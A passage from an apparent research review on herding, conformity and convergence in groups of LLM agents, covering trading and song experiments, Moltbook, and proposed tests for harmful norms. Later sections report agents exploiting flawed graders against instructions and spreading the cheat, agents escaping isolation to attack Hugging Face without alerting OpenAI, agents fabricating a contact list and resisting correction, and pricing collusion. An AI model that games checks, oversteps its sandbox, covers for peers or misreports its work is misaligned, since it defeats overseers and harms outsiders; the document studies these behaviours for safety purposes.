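Li, Wan and colleagues ran another trading experiment to test whether a prompt can give agents a tendency to herd (*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, February 2026). They simulated 253 trading days with 32 agents and five real stocks. Half of the agents began as "technical" traders, who study price movements, and half as "fundamental" traders, who study company accounts. Every ten trading days, each agent saw its own returns, the average profit of the other style and the share of agents using each style, then decided whether to switch.

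Sixteen of the agents were prompted to tend to follow the majority, and the other 16 were left neutral. Li and colleagues scored how closely each agent's switches matched herding, then compared every agent in one group with every agent in the other, which made 256 pairs. By chance alone, the agent prompted to herd would score higher in about 128 of them, counting each tie as half.

The totals were 139 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 140 for GPT-4o mini, 141 for DeepSeek and 174 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Only the Qwen result was statistically significant (p = 0.04). With four models tested, there is about a 15% chance that at least one would produce a result that strong by luck. A prompt that made agents dislike losses had a clear effect on all four models, so the agents did not generally ignore such instructions.

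These results are not strong evidence that agents resist the majority, because all 32 agents saw how popular each style was. If both groups followed the majority equally, the comparison would show no difference. Researchers would have to hide or change the popularity figures to measure how much the agents responded to them.

### Why the results conflict

The song and trading experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain their results.

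The most obvious difference between the trading and song experiments is the agents' private evidence. Each trading agent had a signal with a stated accuracy and could calculate a value from it in one line of arithmetic. An agent choosing among 48 song titles had only a vague impression of each and no way to check it. In earlier Asch-type experiments, models also conformed more on questions that were harder for them.

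The agents also saw other agents' choices in different forms. An agent can use a count beside each song without interpreting it, but a list of trades helps only if the agent works out what earlier traders must have known. Ren and colleagues contrast the Federal Reserve result with the Fin-Bias study, in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. A rating, like a popularity count, gives someone else's conclusion directly. This suggests the form of the information matters in finance too, though nobody has tested which behaviour is more common in live markets.

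Group size and the number of options may also matter. A trading round had only eight turns, while a song world had 720 agents, so small shifts had much longer to build up there. Trading rounds of 20 turns still produced no herding, but they were also much shorter than a song world. The traders had only three actions to choose from, whereas the song agents could read only four of 48 songs and may have used the counts to choose them.

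The two studies also measured different things. In the song study, an agent contributed to divergence if it became even slightly more likely to choose a popular song. In the market study, an agent counted as herding only if it ignored its signal completely. An agent that would normally sell on bad news but passes because others are buying has responded to the crowd without herding by that definition. Both results could therefore be correct, even for the same model.

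Price is a less likely explanation. A stock usually becomes more expensive as others buy it, which discourages followers, whereas a popular song costs no more to recommend. But when Hansen and Lee kept the price fixed, the models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, even though herding would have been profitable in about a third of decisions.

The choice of models probably does not explain the conflict either, because Hansen and Lee used older models, and less capable models herded more in the song experiment.

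### An experiment that could settle it

A matched experiment would give the same models, and human volunteers, four versions of one task. Participants would choose in turn between two fixed-price investments, one of which the researchers know to be better. Their private evidence would be either a signal with a stated accuracy of 70% or a short description that favours the better investment 70% of the time. They would see earlier choices either as a running count or as a list of trades.

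Each version would have one independent world and at least eight influence worlds of several hundred participants each. In half of the influence worlds, the researchers would give a randomly chosen investment a false early lead. Because the lead is assigned at random, any later difference in that investment's share between worlds with the lead and worlds without it must come from following or chance. Every agent would also state what it would choose if its private evidence were favourable and if it were unfavourable, as in the market experiment, so researchers could detect partial shifts as well as complete disregard for the evidence.

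If vague private evidence explains the conflict, agents should herd when they read descriptions, whether they see counts or trades. If the form of the social information explains it, they should herd when they see counts, even if they also have a numerical signal. If they herd only when they have both descriptions and counts, herding requires both causes. If they herd in none of the four versions, the next step would be to increase the number of options from two to 48.

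## Do laboratory findings hold for agents at work?

In most of the experiments described so far, agents made one small decision and researchers controlled everything they saw. Agents at work run for longer, belong to people with different aims and read material from many sources. Two 2026 studies of longer interactions seem to reach different conclusions about whether such agents become more alike. In one, models that talked only to one another stayed within a narrow range of meaning. In the other, tens of thousands of agents on a public site kept writing varied posts and hardly adapted to one another.

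### Conversations with no outside input

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or roles. They did this three times with each of five models. The copies received no input from outside the conversation.

The researchers turned each block of ten rounds into an embedding and measured the distance between embeddings, where 0 means two embeddings point in the same direction. On average, the last 500 rounds were only 0.192 away from the first ten, even though the copies kept using new words. On the same kind of measure, human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, scored 0.140 higher than model conversations.

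Another score measured the variety of meanings within a block. It fell between the early and late rounds, but only by 0.020 on a scale with a maximum of 1 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). So there is good evidence that the conversations stayed close to where they began, but weaker evidence that they became less varied.

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen ways of restoring variety, including rewriting the prompts, mixing models from different families, introducing new material every 30 rounds and training a model to vary its output. None worked reliably. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 2 led one model, Phi-4, to use about 36 times as many different words but cut its distance from the starting point from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for variety made separate conversations less alike, but only because each broke down into its own repetitive nonsense. Most of these tests used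 three runs of 200 rounds per condition, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

A single model that read only its own output also moved away from its starting point at first and then slowed down. At least some of this narrowing, like the drift of the solitary writers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, is therefore probably not conformity.

### A stable average on Moltbook

Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied about 290,000 posts that 38,830 agents made there up to 8 February.

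They averaged the embeddings of all the posts from each day to get a *daily centroid*, then measured *centroid similarity*, the similarity between the centroids of two days. Centroid similarity stayed close to its maximum of 1 after the first few days. They also measured *pairwise similarity*, the average similarity between a post from one day and a post from another, which was low throughout.

The two results are compatible. Suppose agents post equally often about ten unrelated topics every day, and two posts have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. Every day has the same centroid, so centroid similarity between days is 1. But two random posts share a topic only one time in ten, so average pairwise similarity is 0.1. If all the agents then switched permanently to the same topic, pairwise similarity would rise to 1, while centroid similarity between the days after the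 switch would still be 1.

When every embedding has a length of 1, the two measures are related by

pairwise similarity = centroid similarity × L₁ × L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two centroids. Posts that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the centroid shorter. In the example with ten topics, each centroid has a length of 0.316, and 0.316² is 0.1. Any large site with a steady mix of topics will have a stable centroid, however varied its posts are.

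This also removes much of the apparent conflict with Kong and colleagues. Their main measure compares all the text in one block with all the text in another, so it is closer to centroid similarity than pairwise similarity. In both studies, the overall content soon stopped changing. The studies differ on whether individual contributions became more alike, and Kong's evidence on that point is the small fall of 0.020.

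Li and colleagues also measured turnover in phrases of one to five words. The *birth rate* is the share of phrases in use on a given day that had never appeared before. The *death rate* is the share of the previous day's phrases that never appeared again. Both would approach zero if agents were settling on a fixed set of phrases, and neither did. The death rate is too high near the end of the period, because a phrase that returned after 8 February still counts as dead.

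The finding of variety depends on which posts and dates the researchers included. Li and colleagues removed any post that appeared in identical form more than 1,000 times, and their data ended one day before a flood of automated posts about trading a digital token. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that posts in this format made up 96% of all posts on 9 February and 57% of their whole dataset, which ran to the end of the month. Measuring pairwise similarity on the unfiltered posts of 9 February would presumably have shown a very uniform population.

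### Whether the agents responded to one another

To test whether agents learned from votes, Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into consecutive windows, for example of ten posts. Within a window, they picked out the 30% of posts with the best scores and the 30% with the worst. They then checked whether the agent's next window moved toward the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones:

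net progress = (increase in distance from unpopular posts) − (increase in distance from popular posts).

If an agent's distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and its distance from its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, its net progress is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts in each window and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and overlapped almost completely with the shuffled ones, so votes had no visible effect on what agents wrote next.

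Commenting had no visible effect either. After an agent commented on a post, its later posts were no more similar to that post than its earlier ones. The result was the same for posts from that day that the agent had not commented on.

These tests mostly describe agents that wrote many posts. With a window of 20 posts before a comment and 20 after, an agent needs at least 40 posts to qualify, while the average author wrote seven or eight. Most of the less active agents had little chance to adapt. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the median agent was visibly active for 2.48 minutes, and that only about 1% of links between commenters and authors ran both ways.

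Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion about votes. For 9,214 agents, they compared how well posts matched the agent's description of itself before and after its most popular post. The match was worse afterward for 71% of the agents, which the researchers interpret as a response to reward. But agents' posts and comments also drifted away from their descriptions in the first week regardless of any popular post, so some decline would have appeared after almost any date. The other study accounted for this drift by shuffling scores, so its negative result is more convincing. Also, an agent that departs from its own description has not necessarily become more like other agents.

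Feng and colleagues also found that 69% of the 189 larger communities had at least one recurring type of post that an AI judge considered a clear norm. A recurring format might come from a shared template rather than a norm.

Moltbook supplied such a template in the instruction files that its agents regularly download and carry out. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of these files with what the agents did. Every example of how to post in the archived files used the community "general", which received 63% of all posts. Most posts in that community were automated token posts, so the examples are only part of the explanation. Around 1 March, the site rewrote its checklist and told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

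The fall is fairly good evidence that a shared instruction made thousands of agents change together. It is not conclusive, because the new checklist changed several things at once and the researchers had only four days of data after their cutoff date. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the habits that persisted through every change, such as a flattering tone, to the models, but those habits could also come from owners' settings or from instructions the site never changed.

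### How much of Moltbook was human

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that people wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. People could also post through an agent's account themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) cites a security firm's finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per person.

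Ning Li tried to detect human prompting from the rhythm of posts. Agents on Moltbook wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any time. The measure is

coefficient of variation = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap).

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0 for irregularity. If its gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours but the score is 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Ning Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

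Both shares are rough estimates. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts only half the time, at random, would score about 0.71, so the method misses some autonomous agents. It may also count some autonomous agents as human-influenced. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook shortened the interval between check-ins from about four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during the two weeks that Ning Li studied. An agent with ten four-hour gaps followed by 40 half-hour gaps would score about 1.2, even though it had kept to its schedule.

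Ning Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Agents with irregular posting rhythms came back first. This suggests their owners were paying closer attention, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write or prompt the posts.

*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a peak in activity during business hours in North America and Europe as another sign of human involvement. But many of these agents run on their owners' computers, some of which are presumably off at night.

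Nobody knows the exact human share of activity on Moltbook, but it was probably large enough to affect any conclusion about convergence. Thousands of owners with different interests would keep posts varied even if their agents tended to grow alike. An owner can also make posts more uniform by running dozens of agents that advertise the same token. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what agents would do without people, but better evidence about groups of agents that belong to many different owners, which is how many agents are used.

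### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

The agents on Moltbook had no common task, so they had little to gain from copying one another. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed a group of agents that did share a task. They gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a program graded the proofs. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a shared library of every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating.

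After about an hour, the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader and used it to get answers accepted. Those answers went into the library, where other agents learned the method, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the remaining 34 problems.

| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Cheated without holding back | 9% |
| Hesitated at first, then cheated | 5% |
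| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed the flaw | 62% |

Cheating therefore spread across the problems much faster than across the agents. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 used it and 24 protested. Some protesters warned their peers or stopped work, and others complained to the organisers through a channel that nobody was watching.

The five agents that changed their minds are the clearest cases of influence, but even they had other reasons to cheat. Each problem closed as soon as one agent had an answer accepted, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. Some agents also saw cheats pass without punishment and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. This is informational influence, because the library gave them evidence about how the grader worked.

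All these shares come from one run. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, but the share who cheated might have been 5% or 40% in another run, depending on when the first agent found the flaw and how many problems remained. To estimate the effect of influence, researchers would need many runs, some of them without the library, much as the song experiment used separate worlds.

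### Seventeen experiments on copying a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the controlled comparisons that the DeepMind study lacks. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one wrong test, which a correct program always failed. Agents were told not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played.

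When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In the second experiment, teams of 4 or 16 shared a record of their members' earlier code, with each entry labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The gap of 90 points overstates the effect of influence, because agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and a problem that leads one copy of a model to cheat will probably lead the others to cheat too. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without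 the sentence.

A later experiment gives a better estimate, because Vaid prepared the records and varied only how many accepted cheats they contained.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat raised the rate by 41 to 77 points, depending on the model. Shared origin cannot explain the increase, because the agents in each row ran on the same model.

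Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other tasks or versions. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed results describe that one model.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

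The planted cheater did not cause all of this cheating. It had only six neighbours, whereas 11% of the 191 other agents free to choose in each network is about 21 agents. Some agents evidently began cheating without seeing anyone else do it. They may have done so partly because they saw honest agents fail. In a separate test, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did with an empty record. The choice of problem mattered even more. All the cheating in the networks occurred on one of two problems, and on the other all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

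Warnings greatly reduced cheating if they came early enough. In the networks, the rate after three rounds was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they didn't. In small teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

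This seems to contradict the Asch-type experiments, in which one dissenter hardly reduced conformity. Those dissenters only gave a different answer, whereas Vaid's warnings named the faulty test and repeated the rule. The warning's location also mattered, as a message in the team chat worked but a note that an honest agent left in the record of submitted code made almost no difference.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

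In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside investigators from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 533 agents were active on the board during the attack and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators concluded that the agents joined because they expected the attack to help the group cheat the test, and because they were generally inclined to help their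 "peers".

The investigators call their answers preliminary. They studied a limited period, their data lacked some of the agents' communication, and they had so much material that they relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse it. They can be fairly confident that most agents on the board joined the attack, but much less certain how many joined because of the others.

The agents on the board were not a random sample. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, they may have been unusually ready to follow others who were cheating. Anderson concludes that peer influence seems to have made the behaviour worse, but that its strength "is not yet clear".

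The agents also shared a problem. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that before the incident, none of the models had solved 198 of the test's 989 tasks. Those tasks made up 20% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some were impossible, so many agents had the same reason to look for another way to pass. The agents' training was also related. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies one internal research model as the main driver, and Anderson notes that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under other agents made them more likely to defer.

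Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent's reasoning, which mentions two of these causes: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Even if that explanation is accurate, it doesn't show whether the agent would have continued alone.

According to Axios, no agent alerted OpenAI, whereas 24% of the DeepMind agents objected. Selection could explain much of this difference, because the DeepMind library was open to every agent, including those not trying to cheat, while the hidden board mostly attracted agents already breaking rules.

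### When agents at work follow one another

Contact alone doesn't seem to be enough to make agents converge. Agents on Moltbook could read thousands of posts but hardly changed what they wrote. In the other cases, agents with similar tasks could see a shared record of methods that might help them. Vaid found that showing lone agents a working cheat with no author's name raised the number that cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Attributing the cheat to a teammate whose code had passed made no further difference in that experiment. Some of what looks like social influence may therefore be agents picking up a useful technique.

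Agents are more likely to copy a cheat when they can see that it was approved. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. But rejection did not stop the copying. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. An operator would probably do better to keep rejected cheats out of the record, though Vaid did not test this.

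*Memory* affects whether the behaviour lasts. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation. A lack of memory might also help explain why Moltbook's agents adapted so little, but accounts differ on whether they lacked it. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents with no memory between sessions, while 10a Labs lists a memory file among the standard settings.

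The evidence on *competition* is the weakest. Competition gave the DeepMind agents a reason to cheat before the problems ran out, and several of them mentioned it. But cheating also spread among Vaid's agents, which did not lose a problem when a teammate solved it, so competition isn't necessary for cheating to spread. Researchers could measure its effect by repeating the DeepMind task with one change, letting every agent earn credit for problems that others have already solved.

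## How to tell a healthy norm from a dangerous monoculture

The agents in Vaid's experiments picked up cheats from a shared record, but they could have picked up a better way to find bugs just as easily. Agreement would have risen in both cases. Suppose 100 agents all write dates with the year first and all approve a new kind of fraudulent refund. Agreement is 100% on both, but the date format lets the agents share files, while approving the refunds loses money on every fraudulent request.

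We also can't tell whether agreement is healthy just by knowing its cause. Agents can copy one another into a useful convention, and shared training can give them all a good habit. The earlier tests for a norm only show whether a group sustains a behaviour, not whether it benefits anyone.

Five other tests bear more directly on whether a shared behaviour is healthy.

| Test | What to measure | Result that counts against the behaviour |
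|---|---|---|
| Do failures coincide? | How often most agents are wrong on the same case, including new kinds of case | The group fails together far more often than the agents' separate error rates imply |
| Does behaviour change when evidence turns against it? | How often agents drop the behaviour after good evidence against it, and after bad evidence | They keep it despite good evidence, or drop it just as readily for bad evidence |
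| Can the group return after a shock? | How far and how fast the group recovers once outside pressure ends | It stays in a state that its members would not choose from a fresh start |
| Do private and public answers match? | What each agent chooses alone, what it does in the group, and what it thinks the others prefer | Most agents privately reject the behaviour and don't realise that most others do too |
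| Who outside the group bears the cost? | Gains and losses for people who have no say in the behaviour | Members gain because outsiders lose |

These tests come from separate studies, and nobody has validated them as a set. There are no agreed pass marks, and a bad result on one test is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a norm is a dangerous monoculture.

### Do failures coincide?

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, Gradient Institute, 2025) considers a company with five fraud-detection agents. The paper suggests giving all five the same transactions, including frauds unlike any in their training data. If the agents sometimes disagree about familiar frauds but all approve the new ones, they probably share a blind spot.

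One measure they propose is *entropy*, which is zero when the agents are unanimous and highest when they are evenly split. In its simplest form, if a share p of the agents call a transaction fraudulent,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When five agents split three to two, the entropy of their verdicts is 0.97 bits, and when they are unanimous it is 0. Entropy is therefore 0 even when all five correctly catch a fraud, so the company needs to know the right answers to tell correct agreement from shared error. The same is true of the effective number of agents.

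An operator usually doesn't know the right answer to a live case. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a short guide to AI monocultures, therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement in ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign. Independent reviewers should sometimes disagree about an ambiguous case. The advice doesn't apply to norms such as a shared date format, where unanimity is the purpose.

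### Does behaviour change when evidence turns against it?

A group can hold on to a mistake even after being corrected. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. Instead of reporting that there was no list, the Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

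This single incident cannot show how often agents resist correction. Reid and colleagues point out that existing conformity tests measure how readily an agent adopts a wrong answer, not whether it later gives that answer up. A fuller test would let a false belief become established in a group, then supply good evidence against it and count the agents that still act on the belief.

The test also needs a control in which the group's belief is true and the "correction" is false. Otherwise an agent that believes whatever it last read would get a perfect score.

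### Resisting bad advice without ignoring good advice

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposes two methods for making agents less likely to follow wrong peers. An agent that never changed its answer would be immune to wrong peers, but it would also ignore every useful correction.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measures resistance and receptivity in 23 open models, using an Asch-type test with unanimous peers. *Resistance* is the share of its right answers that a model keeps when the peers are wrong. *Receptivity* is the share of its wrong answers that a model corrects when the peers are right.

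| Type of question | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Advanced science, multiple choice | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Factual recall, no options given | 17.8% | 94.3% |

The models followed their peers most on questions whose answers they were least able to check, whether or not the peers were right.

Hussain and Nielbo then tested six methods of reducing conformity. Five of them only changed the prompt and required an immediate answer. On each type of question, the results for these five and for no method at all fell close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose. On the general-knowledge questions, a method called Reflection, which prompts the model to reconsider, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. One of the five, which the researchers had designed to avoid this trade-off,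 raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

The model can't distinguish confident peers who are right from confident peers who are wrong. An instruction can make the model give more weight to its own answer, but it can't specify when the model should do so.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the peers. With those averages, Reflection improves accuracy only if cases where the agent is right and its peers are wrong are at least about twice as common (15.3/7.9) as cases where the agent is wrong and its peers are right. In a group of five agents that err independently and are each right 80% of the time, the chance that a given agent is right while the other four are all wrong is 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.13%. The chance that it is wrong while the other four are all right is 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8.2%, so Reflection would do far more harm than good in this group.

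Now suppose the four peers are copies that always give the same answer and are right only 60% of the time. The two chances become 32% and 12%, and Reflection helps. An operator therefore needs to know whether the peers fail together before deciding how stubborn to make an agent.

The sixth method was to tell the model to reason through the question before answering. In 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, this raised resistance by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 12.4) and receptivity by 9.6 (0.4 to 19.2). In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it had no clear effect on either. It also did not avoid the trade-off on the advanced science questions, which the models usually got wrong. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing an overall pattern, and the interval for receptivity almost reaches zero,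 so the result needs repeating with new questions. The result is plausible, though, because a correct derivation gives the model evidence that didn't come from its peers. Letting an agent look up the answer or run a calculation might help even more, but Hussain and Nielbo did not test this.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, seem to reach a different conclusion about whether peers move models toward right or wrong answers. They tested four small models on 2,500 questions, with answers from six scripted peers. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three gave different wrong ones. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six were right, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

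Much of that contrast comes from the baseline, which already had three peers supporting the right answer. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, followed unanimous peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. But it had already corrected 55.6% of its wrong answers in the baseline, so right peers appeared to have less effect. Hussain and Nielbo instead compared each model with the answers it gave alone, and found that right peers corrected models more often than wrong peers misled them. Qu and colleagues also used smaller and mostly older models than Hussain and Nielbo did.

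In both studies, general prompts were a poor safeguard. In the second, asking models to reflect before finalising an answer cut harmful changes from 63.9% to 41.2% when all peers were wrong, but also cut useful corrections from 52.7% to 33.4% when all peers were right. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also reduced both.

Qu and colleagues found that peers can also lead models to make the same mistake. When a model started with a wrong answer and all six peers agreed on a different wrong answer, it switched to theirs 56.8% of the time. Agents that began with different errors could therefore end up sharing one.

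### Can the group return after a shock?

Researchers can test whether a group recovers from outside influence as De Marzo and colleagues did, by planting stubborn agents in it and later removing them. Some of their groups kept the new opinion after the removal. There was also little self-correction in the song experiment when influence was strong.

Recovery after a disruption is a good sign only if the group returns to a behaviour its members would choose again on the evidence they have. Suppose a hundred purchasing agents use a secure library, and planted agents push them toward an insecure one. If they return to the secure library when the pressure ends, the norm is robust. If the group had started with the insecure library, the same tendency to return would be a defect, because it would undo attempts to fix the problem. Researchers should therefore run the test from both starting points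 and compare the recovery times.

An operator can also restore a group by returning its agents to saved copies of their memories, which Reid and colleagues recommend for long tasks. This limits the damage but doesn't show that the group can recover by itself.

### Do private and public answers match?

*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it in public, believing that most others accept it. Psychologists have found it among students who overestimated how comfortable their peers were with heavy drinking. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) looked for it in groups of AI agents.

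The study used 100 scenarios, ten from each of ten areas of life, with eight models. In one, a neighbourhood association was considering a ban on petrol leaf blowers. In each scenario, the prompts gave 16 of the 20 agents reasons to privately oppose the policy and gave the other four agents reasons to support it. The prompts also told the 16 opponents that others seemed to support the policy, and gave them the goal of sharing their thoughts while fitting in.

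Each run had three stages.

1. Every agent answered a private question about what it truly thought.
2. The group held two rounds of discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. Speakers could read everything said so far.
3. A message from a dissenter raised serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. Two more rounds followed, with ten speakers in each.

A program scored each public statement by looking for words such as "oppose" and "reasonable". An opponent counted as conforming if its statement was supportive or neutral. Dissent counted as spreading if public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after the dissenter's message.

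To test whether the agents were just following the prompt, YS repeated the discussions without the sentence about others' support, without the goal of fitting in, and without either.

| Model | Conformity, full prompt | Without the sentence about others | Without the goal | Without either | Runs where dissent spread (full prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 62.7% | 52.4% | 53.3% | 14% |
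| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 97.4% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 69.1% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 84.1% | 65.2% | 66.1% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 79.3% | 72.4% | 70.1% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9% | 90.1% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 74.9% | 55.4% | 52.4% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 91.6% | 0% |

Removing both parts lowered conformity in seven of the eight models, by 40 points for Llama but only 2 for Kimi. DeepSeek's conformity rose, which is hard to explain. With both parts removed, more than half of the opponents in every model still conformed.

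YS concludes that this rules out obedience to the prompt, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The scenarios still contained social pressure. In the leaf blower scenario, for example, agents read that respected neighbours had praised the ban and that opposing it could look anti-environment. The prompt also labelled the agent's opposition a "private belief", which an agent might take as a reason not to voice it. Because neutral statements counted as conformity, an agent that carefully described both sides would have been classed as hiding its view. Asking agents for a public statement before they had read anyone else's would show how much of the silence came from the discussion.

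After the discussion, YS privately asked opponents running on three of the models what share of the group opposed the policy. The true share was 80%, but the agents underestimated it, with average estimates of 66.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 49.4% for GPT-4o and 41.7% for Kimi. The Kimi result is doubtful because YS also reports that only 0.1% of those agents estimated less than 50%, which would make an average of 41.7% impossible.

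In studies of people, revealing how many others privately disagree has often changed behaviour quickly. This worked less reliably with the AI agents. When the dissenter said that several people privately shared its concerns, dissent spread in 64% of GPT-4o runs and 47% of Llama runs. When it said that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed, dissent spread in 25% and 36% of runs, respectively. Kimi agents did not respond to either message. The agents heard about the poll only from the dissenter, so a result posted by the operator might have had more effect.

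Researchers don't assign private views to working agents, so they would have to compare what each agent chooses alone with what it does in the group. An agent may follow a convention while privately preferring another option, so a mismatch isn't always a bad sign. It becomes a problem if most agents would rather switch and none of them knows that most would.

### Who outside the group bears the cost?

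A behaviour can pass the first four tests and still be harmful. Suppose the pricing agents of ten shops all learn not to undercut one another. They rarely make mistakes together, they adjust their prices when costs change, they return to high prices after a brief price war, and each would privately choose to continue. But customers pay more than they would if the shops competed.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, classes this as *collusion*, meaning cooperation between agents in settings where we don't want it. Researchers could detect it by comparing the prices customers pay when the agents can and cannot observe one another.

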